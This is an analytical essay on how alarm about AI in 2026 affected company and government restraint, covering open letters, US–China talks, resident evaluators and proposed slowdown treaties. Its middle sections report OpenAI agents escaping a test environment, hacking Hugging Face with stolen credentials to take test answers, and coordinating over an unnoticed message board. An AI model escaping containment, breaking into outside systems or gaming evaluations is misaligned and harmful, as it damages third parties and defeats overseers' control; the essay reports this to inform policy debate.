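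People who warn about AI reply that a warning doesn't become false or improper because someone commits a crime after hearing it. To conclude that violence is warranted, a person must also believe it would work, and it almost certainly wouldn't, because many companies and countries are developing AI. The warnings also come from inside the industry. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Maari writes that Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, left Anthropic shortly before the Montreal protest, saying that AI would kill everyone by the end of the decade.

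On this view, the industry is partly to blame because it says AI is inevitable. Altman thought in 2015 that AI was almost certainly unstoppable, and many executives since have said that if their company doesn't build it, another will. A person who believes both that AI will probably kill everyone and that no lawful campaign can stop it is left with despair or force. Wilkins makes a similar argument that people will take matters into their own hands if elected officials ignore them. But companies can fairly say that they sincerely predict AI is inevitable, just as campaigners say their predictions of extinction are sincere.

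Neither side has good evidence about what turns fear into violence. The accused in San Francisco had apparently read about extinction, had spent time in a forum of peaceful campaigners and, according to his lawyer, was mentally ill. His trial might establish which of these influenced him most. Researchers could test whether warnings make other people more willing to accept violence by showing randomly chosen groups the same warning, with or without a claim that nobody can stop AI, and asking what actions they would support.

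## Has the alarm of 2026 led companies and governments to hold back?

Almost everyone who fears AI keeps to lawful methods, such as open letters and campaigns for regulation. Before 2026, these methods had won many promises but done little to slow AI down. In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so, and Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new laboratory, xAI, that July. The statement on extinction risk that May didn't specify any action, and the chief executives who signed it went on competing. At the Bletchley summit in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its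 risks below limits they would set themselves. Many then published safety policies, but they could rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. In the institute's polling, 64% agreed, but neither the United States nor China adopted a prohibition.

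### The Hugging Face break-in and the July letter

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) named the companies as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and Modal Labs, which rents out computing power.

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, found an unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

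Later details alarmed people more. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months with access to what was in effect a shared message board, and discovered this only after the break-in. Sam Altman said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model. Several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the highest danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this when Nolan wrote.

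On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon speed up AI research so much that people could no longer understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted Washington to back work with other countries on tools for controlling how fast AI advances. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to slow down later but didn't want a pause.

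Sources give different counts of the signatories, mostly because the number kept growing. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 on the first day, and Willison (2026) gave 1,324 in early August. Despite that headline, not all the signatories were researchers. A copy of the first day's list, which a GitHub user posted (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*), includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. The signatories all worked for companies that build the most advanced AI.

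| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, so the letter had senior support outside Anthropic. But almost half of the signatories were Anthropic staff, and 267 people signed anonymously, so agreement across the industry looks somewhat weaker than it did in the headlines.

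On 4 September the state politicians who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws also urged the laboratories to slow down together. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) hosts, they called the models' recent behaviour a warning shot and said that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's plan

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown a group of agents attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly behaved, could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

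Amodei thought the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 researchers had plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

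1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

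Amodei committed Anthropic only to outside evaluators, whatever its competitors did. He didn't promise to slow down by any particular amount.

Amodei also described several possible agreements with China, from easiest to hardest, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could require tests before companies release a model. The hardest agreement would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, and compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles without ending deterrence.

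Altman called the idea of resident evaluators "great" and said OpenAI would accept them too. He welcomed federal safety standards but said his company didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. OpenAI also said it would hold off on going public that year while it continued its safety work. Musk responded favourably. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), which described Amodei as probably the most annoying chief executive in the country, reported that Google DeepMind had also joined the call.

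### Incumbents, enforcement and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting Amodei direct the remedy. Anthropic was winning the race, was preparing to sell shares and had boasted of a $30 trillion market. If every company slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested another commercial motive for slowing down, since spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch.

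These are good reasons not to let the companies set the rules themselves. They don't show that a slowdown is unnecessary, because a proposal can benefit its author and still reduce the danger. Anthropic's plan looks less self-serving if Anthropic slows down first than if everyone has to slow down, because Anthropic would lose its lead if the others didn't follow.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Resident evaluators could discover that a company had broken a promise, but they couldn't make the company stop. A company that invites them voluntarily can send them away. Amodei conceded that some agreements between companies would need government support. But President Trump opposed a slowdown, and his treasury secretary had said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

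The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports pacing but criticises Anthropic. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence. Amodei had admitted that a company can influence its rivals' safety practices without being in the lead. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason to accept second place, or a tie for first. On China, he agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

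### What Washington did

The US government had already held back some AI models in the two months before the July letter. Nolan reports that it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. It also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. These were among the strongest restrictions on AI in 2026, and the government imposed them with few published rules. Export controls exist mainly to keep valuable technology from foreigners, so awareness of AI's power may explain these decisions better than fear of losing control of AI.

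Trump's public position changed several times. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the terms binding.

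On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may mean that the government takes the danger seriously, or that it sees superintelligence mainly as a contest between countries.

Members of Congress have proposed stricter rules, but none had become law by 4 December. Transformer's survey that day described three major bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start, but Amodei had warned in September of serious danger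 within 6 to 12 months.

The Democrats' victory in the November elections may make such laws more likely. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that calls for new restrictions are growing. So far the states have led. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027, but none of the three states' laws limits how fast companies can develop AI.

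### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When they met again at the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026).

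Officials were more cooperative in private. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes what she calls the first AI dialogue between the US and China, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. By 26 September the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

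If an AI agent from one country accidentally attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation through an incident channel might prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't limit what either side builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to in June 1963 didn't limit weapons either, though the two governments also signed a nuclear test ban that August.

Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen, and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but didn't define it, which will make any limit on it difficult to verify. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same day that Trump had rejected global rules. He can consistently want a small agreement with China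 and oppose worldwide regulation, but that position leaves little room for the guardrails to be more than minimal.

Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Amodei wants it to do this while negotiating, because a larger American lead would leave more time for safety. China could reasonably conclude that the United States wants both countries to be careful while China falls further behind. Xi's appeals aren't clear evidence of restraint either, because China is behind in the most advanced AI. It would lose less from a slowdown than the United States would, and might gain time to catch up.

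### What the companies did

OpenAI has stopped work several times. On 18 August, after the pause in July, it announced a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), Axios reported. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's head of safety said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported.

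Lotz said that no security incident caused Anthropic's six-week training delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, given that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he described stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Its CEO, Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). If a company uses each new model to build the next, the wait would reduce the number of models it could build in a year. The table shows by how much, assuming the wait simply adds to the time each model takes.

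| Time to build each model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 14% | 42% | 52% |
| 4 weeks | 33% | 68% | 76% |

A waiting period has more effect as AI speeds up research, so it acts as a kind of speed limit. Fourteen days would hardly matter at present unless new models already arrive very quickly. The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because a company could continue its research with older models while it waited.

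Meanwhile, companies kept releasing new models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis described Google's release of 18 November as its fourth in seven weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, soon after shelving its predecessor. Companies sometimes release several versions of one system, so four releases needn't mean four separate advances. They also plan releases long in advance, so Google may have started work on its models before the summer's alarm. But it's hard to see a general slowdown in this record.

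### Which steps can outsiders check?

A company considering slowing down needs to know whether its rivals are really slowing down too. It can learn very little from their statements, since anyone can make one and carry on as before. A commitment is more useful if someone can tell when a company or government breaks it.

| Step in 2026 | Type | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Statement | The named signatures |
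| "Minimum guardrails" | Commitment to agree on terms | Little, until the terms are clear |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | Audit results, if companies publish them |
| US–China incident channel | Commitment | Whether each government uses it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Voluntary commitment | Little, except through resident evaluators |
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Action | Mostly the companies' own accounts |
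| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Action | The model didn't come out |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Action | Customers lost access |
| Tighter chip exports | Action against a rival | Export rules and shipments |

Outsiders can check restraint best when it involves releasing models. But Amodei and the July signatories worry most about AI that companies use internally to build better AI, and a company can withhold a model from customers while its researchers use it every day. Holding back releases may even help the company race, if it frees computing power for research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, such hidden progress makes cheating worthwhile.

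Resident evaluators are therefore probably the most useful of the new measures, though they don't slow anything down themselves. Anthropic had begun working with some by the end of November. Amodei pointed out that the White House accord recommends similar steps to the rest of the industry. The evaluators will influence rivals only if they can report openly on what they see, including work a company would prefer to keep secret.

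### Did fear cause the restraint?

The companies had other reasons to hold back. OpenAI's models had broken into other businesses' systems, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and embarrassment, and it could hardly go on training a model it couldn't contain. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. Anthropic's security work protects the company's most valuable property as well as the public, who could be harmed by stolen AI.

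Restraint may even have pleased investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, according to Parekh. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83, so some of the rise may have been a recovery unrelated to the announcement. Still, the rise does not suggest that shareholders would immediately punish a company for a short delay.

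Racing has other causes too. Before the alarm of 2026, companies were already releasing models to win customers, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. To show that the new warnings backfired, one would need to find a company or government that sped up because of them. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also said so before the summer. The government's restrictions on American models are more likely to be an effect of alarm, and they slowed releases.

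### Incidents and general alarm

The events of July suggest that a specific incident can do more to make companies hold back than years of general warnings did. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 letter, which did not lead to a pause, whereas OpenAI paused training as soon as it understood what its own models had done. Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and urged every leading company to act as if it had happened to them.

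But people were already worried before the incident, which probably brought their concern more signatures and attention. In June, before OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic had published research showing that its models wrote most of its code, and had warned that the world had no way to control the pace if AI research kept accelerating. The July signatories wrote mainly about this acceleration, which was Amodei's other reason. More than a thousand people from rival companies are also unlikely to have agreed on a statement within a week unless someone had begun organising it earlier.

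Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may also have mattered. He signed the July letter while he worked there, and left with a public warning shortly before Amodei's September essay. ABC News presents the agreement among company leaders as following that warning. The events came so close together that nobody can measure their separate effects.

OpenAI, which had the worst known incident, stopped work most often. Similar but less severe incidents happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which didn't announce a delay until November and said no incident had caused it. Comparing so few companies can't prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that incidents cause quick stops, while more general fear takes longer to make a company hold back and does so only if its leader already shares it.

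Restraint after an incident may not last. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, now without live internet access and with a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. These changes address the kind of escape that led to its pauses, but they don't slow the growth of AI's capabilities. A company can therefore fix every fault that an incident reveals and still return to racing.

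## Can people be warned in a way that favours agreement?

Companies that stop only when something goes wrong can start again once they have fixed it. For restraint to last longer, people have to stay worried about dangers that haven't happened yet, and that worry has to lead them towards an agreement. People who give warnings can affect this through what they say and what they propose with their warnings.

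### What secrecy can protect

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies information hazards, the harms that can come from spreading true information. *Types of information hazards* summarises the categories. Specific data, such as the blueprint for a hydrogen bomb, can be hazardous, but so can sharing a general idea without any details or drawing attention to something already known.

The danger in a warning about AI comes from the idea that AI could decide who rules the world, and from the attention the warning attracts. Such warnings rarely contain anything that would help someone build AI.

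Details are easier to keep secret than ideas. In 1940 Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists relied instead on heavy water, and the Allies attacked their supply. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He took this as a sign that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

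Keeping quiet about superintelligence can gain very little time now that the American and Chinese presidents discuss it at summits. Secrecy could still protect technical details, such as a much more efficient way to train AI. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for an international slowdown, one reader wanted governments to stop researchers from sharing such discoveries, noting that Google had published the transformer design its competitors then built on. A co-author of the proposal replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another reader added that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other knowing.

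Keeping quiet about the danger itself causes other problems. A president who privately agreed to slow American AI would have trouble explaining the sacrifice to voters who had never heard why it was necessary. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence, and officials would have to rely on rumours, like Altman's claim in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". There is therefore a much stronger case for publishing evidence of danger than for publishing new methods, although the two sometimes overlap. The report that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face was a warning, but it also publicised how good the models were at hacking.

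### Which beliefs a message changes

Four common messages about AI are likely to change different beliefs.

| Message | Belief it changes | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will decide who rules" | How much winning matters | More racing, and more reason for sabotage |
| "AI may escape everyone's control" | How bad a disaster would be, whoever causes it | Restraint becomes worthwhile if others join in |
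| "The other side is racing" | Whether a rival would hold back | Even frightened people race |
| "The other side is worried too" | Whether a rival would hold back | Frightened people hold back, and others may exploit the rival's caution |

The last message helps only with people who already fear a disaster. In the trust game at the start of this topic, a side does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 45% likely to do the same. Raising its estimate from 30% to 60% would lead it to hold back instead of racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, where disaster is less bad, the side would still race after the same change, because it could easily beat a rival that held back.

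The message also has to be true. Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* asked students about a six-month worldwide pause like the one proposed in the 2023 open letter. About 35% supported it and 43% opposed it. The students don't speak for China's leaders, but an American who claimed that all educated Chinese people wanted a pause would be exaggerating.

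Making people more hopeful about an agreement could have some of the same effect as making them more afraid. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that races alone gets 7, and two sides that both hold back get 0 each. If an agreement brought each side 8, for example through safe AI that both could use, the game would become a trust game without anyone being more afraid. But each side would then need to be 90% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. A writer for Semafor wondered whether optimism might win more support for a slowdown than fear has. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, answered that his team had aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion.

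### What experiments have found

The most relevant large experiment dates back to a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone in the experiment was told that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short messages. One urged the United States to invest heavily and stay ahead. The other two warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

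The version with Musk reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Hawking's version made the same point about war but had no clear effect, so the drop may be partly due to the messenger or to chance. None of the messages clearly changed support for cooperation with China. Testing three messages against two opinions meant six comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time.

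Many respondents also didn't see military investment and cooperation as alternatives. The correlation between their answers on the two was only −0.05, and the researchers concluded that anyone warning about an arms race has to explain the trade-off between them. Everyone in the experiment received news of a race, so it can't show the effect of that news alone. The experiment also concerned war between countries, not AI that escapes its developers' control.

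Other studies each cover part of the question.

- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their minds more. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and a belief in the danger isn't yet support for a treaty.
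- *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. But people who campaign to protect jobs may not want the same treaty as people who fear extinction.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had people in seven countries, including the United States and China, choose between randomly varied regulations, some national and some international. Everyone read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks first, so the study doesn't compare ways of warning.
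- *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* described a crisis in which China was about to hand its military to a self-improving AI, and asked people whether they would authorise a military strike. In the scenario, the national security team unanimously recommended the strike, so the answers say little about how people would respond to an ordinary warning.

No large experiment appears to have tested whether a warning about a race or a warning about losing control produces more support for a treaty that binds both countries. Such an experiment would be cheap, and campaigners are choosing their messages without that evidence.

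Poll answers about AI depend on what the question asks people to give up. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (April 2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. RAND also found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. This fits the idea that awareness of AI's power makes people want to win, though people who already admired the technology may have learned more about it.

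### What a warning needs beside it

Some conservative men in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. Their worry about China could therefore lead them to support or oppose restraint, depending on whether the proposal also covered China.

A limit on both countries is useful only if each can check that the other obeys it. Computing power is the easiest thing to check, because inspectors can measure it and few companies have enough for the most advanced work. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that inspectors could now, or soon, verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how the developer divides it between training and running models.

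*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties have overcome. Engineers would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. Governments would also need to already have a partial inspection system running, so that they could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to.

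*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that made verification a priority could have minimal ways to check compliance within months and robust ones within a few years. If governments wait for a catastrophe before they start, they may not have that long. The think tank IFP therefore wants American officials to use their AI talks with China to prepare verification now. Preparing commits neither side to a slowdown, so people who disagree about the danger could support it.

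Each side also needs assurance that the other won't dominate it if it holds back. Otherwise, a government that fears domination more than disaster will refuse even a treaty it can verify. Frightened people also need something lawful to do, such as campaigning for a specific bill or reporting a violation to an inspector who can act on it. Two detailed proposals are designed to provide all of this. They differ most in how long AI development should stop and what would happen if someone cheated.

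### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more capable general AI systems, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition that imposed the halt, and people could go on using existing AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.

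The draft bans training a model with more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory.

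The draft also bans some research, a ban that Scher and colleagues say they regret. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 calculations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

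Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their proposed coalition would therefore offer other countries security and access to AI, and deny chips to those that refused to join. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

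That wording leaves room for sabotage and perhaps for military force. Such threats might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power they could start the war that the agreement is partly meant to prevent. If the violator were the United States or China, the coalition would be threatening one of its own two leaders. The agreement would therefore depend on both countries continuing to prefer the halt to a race. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

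Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The system might be harder to abuse if it limited who could inspect what, but a ban on research would still be harder to reconcile with a free society than a register of chips.

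The draft may also be going out of date. It relies mainly on controlling training, and Scher and colleagues warn that this won't be enough once AI can do much of the research needed to improve AI. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which would require more intrusive inspections. This point may be close, since Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

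### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", published in July 2026, describes a future in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume around 2040 if they have learned to make superintelligence safe. The project expects any treaty to collapse eventually, so it wants to use the time gained rather than halt AI indefinitely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project puts the chance of such a plan happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo adds that even if it did happen, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%.

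Both countries would declare their large data centres and open them to inspection. Companies would publish their research but not the finished models. Rivals and scientists could then see and criticise dangerous work as it happened, and a worried public would have evidence to use in lawful campaigns. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten) that the two countries could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. He thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie.

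The authors calculate that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If spies had a 20% chance of finding it each year, it would have an 11% chance of staying hidden for ten years. If better methods cut the time needed to three years, its chance of staying hidden that long would be 51%. *Additional research for Plan A* admits "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, today's huge data centres could reach it in months, so the present race would be even more dangerous. His argument is a good reason to prefer the plan to a race, but it doesn't show that the plan would hold.

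The most unusual part of Kokotajlo's proposed deal is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada, or in other countries willing to host them. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival. If the deal collapsed, each side could seize or disable the other's new data centres, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had before the deal. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by contrast, a state might have to fire missiles at a rival's own territory. Kokotajlo hopes his plan would make a third world war less likely, though he says it could still start one.

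### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, worries about the computing power that would accumulate during the deal, growing about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's improvement of itself about five times faster. If the deal broke down, self-improvement that would have taken a year without the extra computing power would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Monthly inspections could miss it entirely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies the same problem, and concludes that an agreement between equally capable countries holds only if a country that cheats needs a long enough lead to gain a decisive advantage.

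Kokotajlo answers that public research records would reveal violations almost at once, but Davidson doubts that a country would act on them. Fear of retaliation deters states from launching a nuclear attack, but here it would deter a state from punishing a violation, because its own data centres would be destroyed in return. Suppose China thought it would lose 30% of everything it valued if its data centres were destroyed. Even if destroying the American data centres would remove the danger, China would do better to let the United States carry on unless it saw more than a 30% chance that this would end in total ruin.

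Enforcement would therefore depend on people remaining very frightened. A warning that persuaded leaders to sign an agreement in 2029 would have to persuade their successors too, after years in which AI had made their countries richer and nothing terrible had happened. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could eventually destroy a violator's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

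Kokotajlo says the high cost is deliberate, because countries shouldn't destroy data centres over a trade dispute. He accepts that a country might call its rivals' bluff, but argues that the rivals would let it proceed only if they thought the danger fairly small, and that the world would have gained several years to prepare. He worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous by mistake. A critical essay also called *AI 2040* welcomes the plan's openness but objects that the plan lacks procedures for making such decisions.

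Davidson would rather ban new chip factories and data centres at first and let software improve slowly, so that nobody would have a stockpile of chips to race with if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo calls this reasonable, but points out that countries can destroy chips but can't uninvent better software. Davidson also fears that Plan A would help China to catch up and then win if the deal failed. Parity with America might persuade Beijing to sign, but this risk makes it a reason for Washington to refuse.

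Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. It could, for example, require them to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by 25–50%. He argues that China would catch up only a little, because it copies so many American advances that slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a warning would need to persuade only one government at first. But if Chinese companies can advance without American discoveries, the United States would lose its lead, and its public would be much less willing to keep going slowly.
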